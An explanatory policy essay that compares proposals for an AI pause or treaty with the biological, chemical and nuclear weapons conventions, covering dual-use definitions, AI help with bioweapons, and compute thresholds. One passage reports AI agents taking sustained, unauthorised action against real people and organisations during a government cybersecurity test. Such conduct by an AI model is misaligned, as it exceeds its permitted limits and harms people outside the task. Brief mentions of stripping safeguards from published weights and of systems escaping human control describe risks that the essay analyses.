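# AI governance compared with biological and nuclear weapons control: dual-use technology and the feasibility of a long pause

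## Background: the weapons treaties and the AI systems compared with them

Proposals for international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use a weapons treaty as their model. Some call for a pause, meaning an agreed or imposed halt to increasing AI capabilities beyond a stated limit, and a few want it to last for years. No international pause on AI has ever been in force, so both supporters and opponents argue from precedent, most often the control of nuclear weapons and sometimes the ban on biological ones. Nuclear physics, biology and AI are all dual-use, in that the same knowledge and equipment serve civilian and military ends.

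### Three treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 member states, and four more have signed it, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that state or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Talks on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A working group has since resumed work on compliance and verification. In September 2026 it had five negotiating days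 left and several unresolved disputes, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The Soviet Union secretly violated the ban. Yet biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared, which CBW Events attributes in major part to the convention.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 191 states have joined. Unlike the BWC, the NPT bans the weapon for only some members. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept disarmament as a goal. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and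 the treaty offers them cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that second promise. Every treaty member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement, under which inspectors verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to the IAEA, 182 of these states had agreements in force by May 2023 and four did not. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the agency inspects only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. The agency cannot punish violators, but its board can refer violations to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

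The system is under strain. In June 2026 the agency's director general told the board that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian nuclear sites hit by military attacks in June 2025. The agency therefore could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the treaty's five-yearly review conference had ended in deadlock over Iran a few weeks earlier, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. Anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" should consider these problems as well as the agency's decades of successful inspections.

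The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which was modelled on the IAEA, carries out routine inspections, investigates allegations and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. Syria lost some of its rights under the convention because it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. Erath (2026) writes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, despite the ban and a general view that they have little military utility. The convention comes up less often in arguments about AI than the other two treaties. Comparing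 it with them is useful, but the comparison is imperfect because chemical plants and biological laboratories differ in more than whether they are inspected.

### Making a frontier AI model

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general AI models at a given time. Each is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out roughly random. During a training run, the program predicts what comes next at each point in a very large collection of text, computer code and other data, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Further training then rewards answers that human or automatic graders rate highly. The result is a set of weights that the program can use to answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks.

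Specialised chips do this arithmetic, thousands of them at once, in data centres. People in the field call the computing power "compute" and measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that goes into it:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of running time

For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days. Capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises over time as better methods extract more capability from the same number of operations.

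Training a model is expensive and requires large facilities, but the product is a computer file containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that very little can be done to stop the spread of weights after publication. A recipient can also remove the safeguards cheaply with a little extra training. Models already published would therefore stay in circulation during a pause on new training runs.

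Private companies make nearly all of these models. According to Klyman and Piliero, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. In late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strongest models with downloadable weights come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. By contrast, states ran the early nuclear weapons programmes themselves. A treaty on AI would bind governments, which would then have to make firms with a great deal of money at stake comply.

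### Who compares AI with what

In 2023 a group of leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no institution. The institutional proposals that followed drew mostly on nuclear models. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, both proposed an international agency like the IAEA. According to Klyman and Piliero, Altman also suggested a model based on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates domestic power plants. A government can set up a national regulator like this on its own, but an agency like the IAEA needs the consent of rival states.

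Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also held up the IAEA as an example. When an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work on the first atomic bomb, Hassabis called for an international institution to govern AI but did not explicitly endorse the comparison with the bomb. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the exchange in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which argues against modeling AI governance on nuclear non-proliferation.

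Researchers have taken a wider range of lessons from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use the analogy. Some draw on the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of the 1940s to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. One, "Chips for Peace", borrows from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" and would share the benefits of AI among participating states while restricting what outsiders can buy. Another adapts nuclear deterrence, with each great power holding back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. This last approach requires no agreed halt, so someone can find the nuclear comparison persuasive and still have no reason to favour a pause.

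The biological comparison has fewer advocates. Its clearest statement is *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* (2023), by Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind that year's open letter for a six-month pause in AI development. She argues that nuclear power, though safe, never recovered its reputation because the public learned of the bomb first and accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima followed. Biology went better, in her account, because the superpowers agreed during the Cold War that biological weapons were in nobody's interest. That "pause on the biological weapons arms race" gave scientists and regulators time to set strict standards, and biotechnology flourished under them. Her example is how quickly researchers turned mRNA technology into a COVID-19 vaccine.

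Javorsky's argument relies on both a treaty that bans a weapon and the domestic rules that govern drugs and laboratories. She says the treaty made room for the rules but offers no evidence, and drug regulation could well have developed without the BWC. The pause she describes also applied only to weapons work. Civilian biology continued throughout, whereas the letter she supported asked companies to stop developing more powerful AI of any kind.

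Klyman and Piliero also mention the BWC as a model that might be feasible for AI, alongside agreements on outer space and naval incidents. They think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, and would rather limit what states do with AI than try to tightly control its development. Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear framework on three grounds: AI has far more uses, it has no input that suppliers can withhold the way they withhold enriched uranium, and its strategic value grows gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a state's position. They concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would undermine the third ground, but they consider the idea unproven. They prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as models.

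Afina and Lewis hold a similar view and suggest drug regulation and the UN's climate panel as models. They argued in part that, as of mid-2023, there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Their other objection, that software is difficult or impossible to contain, would still apply if such evidence emerged.

### What an argument by analogy has to show

All of these arguments have the same structure: control of some weapon worked or failed because of certain features of the technology or the politics around it, AI has the same features, and so control of AI will go the same way. Such an argument can fail because the features did not cause the outcome or because AI lacks them.

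A long list of similarities between nuclear weapons and AI is not enough to show whether AI can be controlled. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences. Two of the similarities are catastrophic risk and an origin in great-power competition. Catastrophic risk gives governments a reason to want control, and great-power competition, if anything, makes control harder to agree on, but neither is evidence of whether control is possible. Nuclear control was helped by the fact that plutonium and highly enriched uranium leave measurable traces, which inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. If AI had a similar feature, it would matter more than most of the similarities on the list.

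Critics of the comparison have to meet the same standard. The fact that AI is software matters only because nuclear control depended on physical materials, and only to the extent that AI does not. Critics differ in emphasis on how much AI's dependence on chips helps control it. Horowitz and Kahn stress that the chip bottleneck is temporary and can be evaded. Klyman and Piliero regard the need for advanced chips as the one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear technology.

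Few states appear to have wanted biological weapons since 1975, but it is unclear whether the BWC is the reason. If it is, the treaty is an encouraging precedent for a ban without inspectors. But generals may have already concluded that the weapons were of little use to them, in which case the treaty is a poor guide to controlling a technology that armed forces are keen to have.

For the comparison to hold, the outcomes must also be similar. All three treaties restrict weapons but allow civilian work on the underlying technology, and the NPT and the BWC commit their members to assisting with that work. Their successes are evidence that states can forgo a weapon. A halt to more capable AI would also restrict a commercial technology, which is a larger demand. Supporters of a pause can answer that a limit on new models would leave existing ones in use, much as the NPT allows power reactors to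 keep running.

Hatz argues that critics who dwell on the differences miss much of what the nuclear analogy is for. It supplies a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry between states, it warns of approaches that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of this requires AI to resemble a bomb very closely. A forecast that states could hold a limit on AI for years does require it, at least in the features on which success depended. These are the candidates:

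- Generality. A technology with a few civilian uses costs less to restrict than one that runs through most of an economy.
- The object of the ban. A treaty can forbid a purpose, a thing or a quantity, and each demands a different kind of evidence from whoever has to prove a violation.
- Distinguishability and integration, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and industries already rely on the technology.
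- Excludable inputs, things a technology needs that a few suppliers can withhold.
- Verification: what inspectors or satellites could observe, and what states would have to reveal in the process.
- Military usefulness. States give up weapons they do not much want more readily than weapons they do.
- Stigma, the sense that decent governments do not own or use such a thing.
- Durability. A limit that holds in its first year may fail in its fifth, if better methods allow a violator to reach the forbidden capability with less compute and in less time.

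## What "dual-use" means, and how a general-purpose technology differs

People who call AI "dual-use" may mean either of two things. In export control, a dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive goods, uses this definition. American rules on pathogen research use the term more broadly, for work that could affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security, with or without a military connection. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 briefing from a European think tank, compares these definitions and reports that governments had not agreed whether advanced AI counts as dual-use.

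The distinction between civilian and military uses is different from the distinction between beneficial and harmful ones. An army laboratory may develop a vaccine, and a civilian may release a pathogen. A treaty against military use binds governments, but a rule against harmful use also has to cover companies, laboratories and individuals. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, suggests that only the leaders of the nuclear states could cause a global catastrophe during the Cold War, but that the spread of biological techniques has since given many individuals that potential.

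Arguments about AI draw on both senses, with military use behind fears of an arms race between the United States and China, and harmful use behind fears that a terrorist could get help from a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, applied "dual-use" to general models that might help people develop biological weapons, break into software or deceive the public. It also covered models that might copy themselves, which would be dangerous even without a malicious user. The European Union's AI Act does not use the term for AI models.

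Officials also apply the term "dual-use" to materials such as uranium, equipment such as fermenters, knowledge such as a genetic sequence, and finished systems such as rockets. Export controls mostly cover physical goods, because weapons programmes have historically depended on them and a government can refuse a licence or stop a shipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's export regulation also cover some software, but they exempt software "generally available to the public". CFG considers it unclear how such rules would classify a general AI model. Read literally, the exemption would cover any model whose weights a company has published, even though nobody can recall published weights.

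### General-purpose technologies

General-purpose technologies are rarer than dual-use ones. Economists use the term for a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps getting better and cheaper, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Electricity is the standard example. Factories, homes and railways adopted it, its price fell for decades, and it made the refrigerator and the radio possible.

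Almost any technology has some military use, since armies need lorries and bread, so we can't tell much from the label "dual-use" about how hard a technology is to control. That depends more on how easily its military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the military and the civilian economy. Nuclear technology is dual-use but not general-purpose. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, and most industries have no use for a reactor. Electricity is general-purpose, and a country that gave it up would lose most of its economy, rather than the single source of electricity it would lose by giving up nuclear power.

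AI fits the economists' definition of a general-purpose technology well. It has users in most industries, it is improving quickly, and it is already leading to inventions in other fields. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes systems that predict protein structures, design working antimicrobial molecules and help junior researchers carry out gene editing.

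The definition applies to a technology as a whole, not to each thing people make with it. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but an electric fence is not. A government could therefore restrict some AI systems without restricting AI in general. Frontier models make this harder because one model may write software, tutor students and analyse satellite images, and restricting it affects all of those uses.

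### Whether AI is a weapon

Horowitz and Kahn, in their AI Frontiers article, conclude that AI is "not a weapon at all" but a general-purpose technology. They accept that armed forces are building AI into weapons, but they expect its most common uses to be commercial, or military uses other than weapons, such as tools that help commanders make decisions. In June 2025, they also considered it uncertain whether AI would really help people make weapons of mass destruction. Even if it did, they argue, it would be only one of several things that help, just as having more people with physics doctorates makes it easier for a country to build such weapons, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees as they regulate arms.

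One reply is that a particular AI system can be dangerous in itself, whatever is true of AI in general. Trager, writing three years earlier, argues this about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. A state could produce them in very large numbers because it would not need a soldier to control each one. Even their designers would find their behaviour hard to predict, because a weapon that an enemy can predict is easy to defeat. Victims might be unable to tell who attacked them. Trager doubts that anyone can stop the spread of simple armed drones, but he thinks large, coordinated swarms may need a major power's resources and could come under a non-proliferation agreement.

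Horowitz and Kahn could accept most of this, since their claim is about AI as a whole. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave hospitals and software companies free to use AI, although enforcing it would require stopping people from converting commercial software into weapons. Even if countries agree that something is a weapon, they may not agree to ban it. Trager reports that by the end of 2021, eight years of UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced virtually no common ground.

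Systems that escape human control are a more serious problem for their position. The idea of dual use assumes a user who chooses between good and bad ends. If a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, a harmless request can end in harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026). These incidents fall far short of a system that nobody can stop, but they did involve harmful behaviour that no user had asked for.

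If the system itself is dangerous, its good uses are not a sufficient defence. Engineers would reject a reactor design that was likely to explode, however many homes it could power. Trager mentions the Chernobyl reactor as a case where designers seem to have put efficiency ahead of safety, and he fears that competition will push AI companies to do the same. Horowitz and Kahn regard superintelligence as unproven, so the underlying disagreement is about how likely uncontrollable systems are and how soon they might arrive, which calling AI a general-purpose technology does not settle.

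### What separates peaceful from harmful use in five cases

A uranium enrichment plant increases the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons programmes generally want about 90 per cent. The same kind of plant can produce either kind of uranium. For military use, the operator would have to enrich the uranium much further and then make it into a weapon, usually somewhere else. Both steps involve a material that inspectors can weigh and sample.

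A fermenter is a vessel that keeps microbes fed and at the right temperature. Brewers use fermenters to make beer, and drug companies use them to make vaccines. An attacker could grow a dangerous organism in the same vessel, but would then have to turn the harvest into a weapon. Even finding the organism might be weak evidence of a weapons program, because some vaccine makers have good reasons to grow dangerous ones. An inspector might have to ask how much of it the maker was growing and where it went next.

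A pathogen's published genome is knowledge, a file listing the letters of its genetic code. Researchers use such files to develop diagnostic tests and vaccines. Trager notes that the genome of smallpox, which killed more than 300 million people in the twentieth century, is public. To do harm with the file, someone would need to have the DNA made and then produce a working virus from it, which takes equipment, materials and skill. When Trager wrote, most companies that make DNA to order voluntarily screened their customers and the sequences requested, but some did not. Chan and colleagues see making the DNA as the natural step for a safeguard, though they warn that AI-assisted design is straining this screening.

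An AI chip does much the same arithmetic for a translation tool as for a targeting system, so its owner only has to run a different program to switch between them. The number of chips also matters, since a few hundred are too few to train a frontier model. CFG notes that several American universities have 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research, and it argues that treating every chip as a dual-use item may be an overreaction. It would prefer to monitor where chips accumulate and what their owners do with them.

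With model weights, the only thing that changes between uses may be the request someone types in. For example, the two Claude models that Anthropic described in September 2026 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards and in who gets access. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of both the safeguards and access. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that developers cannot repair weaknesses in copies that other people are running.

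Some specialised models need a slightly larger change before they can be misused. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model designed to minimise toxicity. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, tried to prevent misuse by leaving viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers trained the model further on such viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

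How much damage a request can do on its own depends on the type of harm. A cyberattack takes place inside computers, so a capable model can carry out much of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model the company's highest rating for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A biological attack also requires physical work. A model's answer is only knowledge, like the published genome, and the attacker still has to act on it in a laboratory.

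### AI assistance with biological weapons

Rules about use are hardest to apply in biology, because honest and malicious users may need much the same help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI to predict which mutations would let the virus evade immunity, which helps vaccine designers keep up with it. The same predictions would interest someone trying to make a virus more dangerous in this way. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up work on vaccines, antimicrobials and diagnostic tests, and argue for safeguards aimed at the most dangerous abilities so that ordinary research can continue.

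Models now do very well on written tests. On 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, GPT-6 Astra scored 56 per cent, according to OpenAI, while 36 expert virologists had averaged 22 per cent. But on 108 questions about errors in common published laboratory procedures, the model scored 41 per cent and strong human experts scored 54 per cent. AISI found that models first overtook biologists with doctorates on its open-ended questions in 2024 and were well ahead by 2025.

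These scores measure what a model knows, but an attacker would also have to understand and use the answers. Two studies found that novices can do so, at least in written plans and computer-based tasks. In a study by AISI, people without expertise who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the participants were not getting all the help available.

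Results in a real laboratory were much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

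So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

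Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps much more with digital tasks than with physical ones. They also report that, according to a later analysis, people overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and newer models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Keener participants may have used it more, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and its modest result may not hold for models from late 2026.

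Developers already take seriously the possibility that their models could help novices create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, a level meant for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI describes the rating as a precaution that further laboratory studies might change. The model did not reach "Critical", the level for models that could either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process without human intervention.

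Anthropic similarly judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, it had written that the earlier Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups.

These are companies' assessments of their own products. In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments and run larger tests with human participants. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that several companies added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but weaker than evidence that the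 models do help.

Nevertheless, since Horowitz and Kahn compared AI with physics doctorates, AI's help with planning and analysis has become well documented, although its help at the laboratory bench has not. The comparison is also flawed because a doctorate takes years, during which teachers get to know the student, whereas a published model gives immediate answers to strangers.

A developer can still argue that its model adds little to the danger. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The participants did no laboratory work, and the company acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a single release, since withholding Beam would not remove Kimi K3.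 But if every developer used this test, total risk could keep rising, because each model could pass while being slightly more helpful than the last.

General models can also put specialised biological tools within reach of more people. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. Its researchers examined 57 leading tools in detail and found that 61.5 per cent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general models help both experts and non-experts use these tools in dual-use ways. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, predicts that AI agents will coordinate several tools at once, bringing large scientific benefits and new routes to misuse.

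Developers have two main ways to help vaccine researchers without helping attackers. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which AISI found effective for protein models with public weights, though further training may undo it. They can also vet users, as Anthropic does when it relaxes its biology safeguards for approved life scientists. Vetting can stop a lone attacker who depends on that company's model, but not a government that trains its own or anyone who can download a model nearly as good.

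## What a treaty can forbid: a purpose, a thing or a quantity

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical protection or other peaceful purposes, in the wording UNODA gives. It does not list any diseases. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for the hostile use of such agents. Lawyers call the test of peaceful justification the general purpose criterion, a term that does not refer to general-purpose technologies.

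A vaccine maker may keep anthrax bacteria in a freezer and grow more of them, because it needs them to develop and test its product. If it held several tonnes but sold only a few thousand doses a year, the quantity would have no peaceful explanation. Article IV would then oblige the company's government to step in, even if nobody had built a bomb.

This wording is strong because it covers agents nobody has invented yet. Members have confirmed this at their five-yearly meetings without having to amend the convention. In 1986 they declared that it applies to artificially created agents as well as natural ones, and in 1996 they added the components of agents and any use of genome studies (Pearson, 2001, *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference*). *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) argues that the same words already cover pathogens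 designed with AI.

Violations of a ban on a purpose are hard to prove because they depend on intent. A camera can show that a facility has a fermenter, but not what its owner plans to do with it. Bijl and colleagues consider this the critical weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, and they add that members disagree about what its definition covers. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping a crop pest from aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the convention did not apply to insects. In 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine had American-backed biological weapons programmes, and other governments dismissed the charge as disinformation.

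They propose judging laboratories by their conduct instead. Assessors would look for high-risk agents held without good reason, weak management oversight, careless record-keeping and safety planning, and refusal to open the work to outsiders. They would place a laboratory in one of four tiers for each of these, and could average the results. A laboratory in the worst tier could face a formal investigation without anyone having to accuse its government of making weapons.

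This would give inspectors something to observe, but averaging the four ratings is a mistake. A well-run weapons programme might get the worst possible rating for dangerous agents and the best on the other three counts. Its average would be 1.75, on a scale where 1 is safest.

### Nuclear devices and chemical schedules

The NPT bans a thing, whatever its purpose. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, members without nuclear weapons may not make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". A government therefore cannot justify building a device by saying it is only for digging canals, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to do with nuclear explosions. Article V offers these members the benefits of other states' peaceful explosions, so that they do not need to build a device themselves.

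A country that explodes a nuclear device therefore has no innocent explanation. But the ban applies late. The treaty protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which lets a country acquire much of what it would need for a bomb, and it does not specify when "manufacture" begins. IAEA inspections make up for this because they can reveal diversion of nuclear material before a device exists.

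The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon resembles the BWC's. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty also lists chemicals in schedules, but the *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, states that these "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the definition includes chemicals that appear on no schedule.

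The schedules determine how closely inspectors watch each chemical. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes three groups:

- Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses, and no country may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Ricin is one, and researchers use small amounts of it.
- Schedule 2 chemicals can serve as weapons or as ingredients for them, but also have commercial uses, for example in inks and flame retardants. Sites must declare them above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, and inspections can begin at ten times those amounts, according to UK government (2025) guidance.
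- Schedule 3 chemicals have large civilian markets. Phosgene, once a battlefield gas, goes into plastics. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) puts the limits at 30 tonnes a year for a declaration and 200 for an inspection.

Exceeding one of these quantities is not a violation, except for the ceiling on Schedule 1. A plastics factory can make 300 tonnes of phosgene as long as it declares the production and admits inspectors. A kilogram of the same gas is below every threshold, but it is a chemical weapon if a terrorist intends to use it in an attack.

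Lists also go out of date. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the schedules stayed the same from 1997 until June 2020, despite public claims that Soviet scientists had worked on a newer class of nerve agents, the novichoks. Members took up the matter only after someone used a novichok to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in England in March 2018. The general definition already banned using a novichok as a weapon, but the strict monitoring rules for Schedule 1 did not cover novichoks until the amendment took effect, 27 months after the attack.

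### A ban on "AI weapons"

A ban on AI weapons modelled on the BWC would forbid AI systems that have no peaceful justification. Hardly any frontier model would fit that description. A quantity of anthrax can exceed any medical need, but it is hard to name a level of AI capability that has no commercial use. The ban would cover specialised software, such as a program that steers attack drones to their targets, but not a general model that could do similar work after some further training.

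A broader ban on any AI that an army uses would cover too much, including translation and hospital software. Neither version would cover a system that causes harm nobody intended, because no one involved has a hostile purpose. Many supporters of a pause fear this kind of harm most, and a ban on AI weapons would not prevent it even if every country obeyed.

### A ban on superintelligence

Superintelligence means, roughly, AI that is much more capable than people. In early September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills to ban it in both the United States and Britain. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI work until a new federal department had set safety rules. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie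 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

Cappelletti reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

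Other definitions of superintelligence set the bar higher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, uses the term in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) for systems that are vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, includes the ability to evade human control in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. S. 2938, a US Senate bill that would set up a testing programme, refers to systems that match or exceed human cognition in most domains, operate alone for long periods and may modify themselves to escape control,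 according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

The scope of such a ban depends on how a court reads "exceeds". If it means beating people at one kind of thinking, the ban would cover chess programs. If it means beating them at everything, a dangerous system could escape the ban by being bad at something trivial. Current models are uneven in this way. GPT-6 Astra, for example, beat human experts on one set of laboratory questions and lost to them on another.

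### A ban on large training runs

A ban can also name a quantity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Several laws and proposals now use such a threshold, though most do not forbid anything above it. The last column of this table gives the time 10,000 chips would need to reach each threshold if each could do 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of that speed.

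| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, lower threshold | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | Training is illegal | 3 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes a general model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | 29 days |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety and reporting duties can apply | 289 days |
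| S. 2938 (US Senate bill) | 10²⁶ | The model counts as "advanced" for the testing programme | 289 days |

The figure for S. 2938 comes from the bill-tracking site CongressDocket. The enacted laws use compute much as the chemical treaty uses tonnage, to decide which companies need closer scrutiny. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose making the upper threshold the legal limit and barring anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the table, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one.

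A numerical limit is appealing because chips, running time and electricity are physical quantities. But compute is an input, and a model that uses a lot of it can still be harmless. A cap would restrict a large weather model, for example, unless the treaty made an exception. Scher and colleagues propose exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

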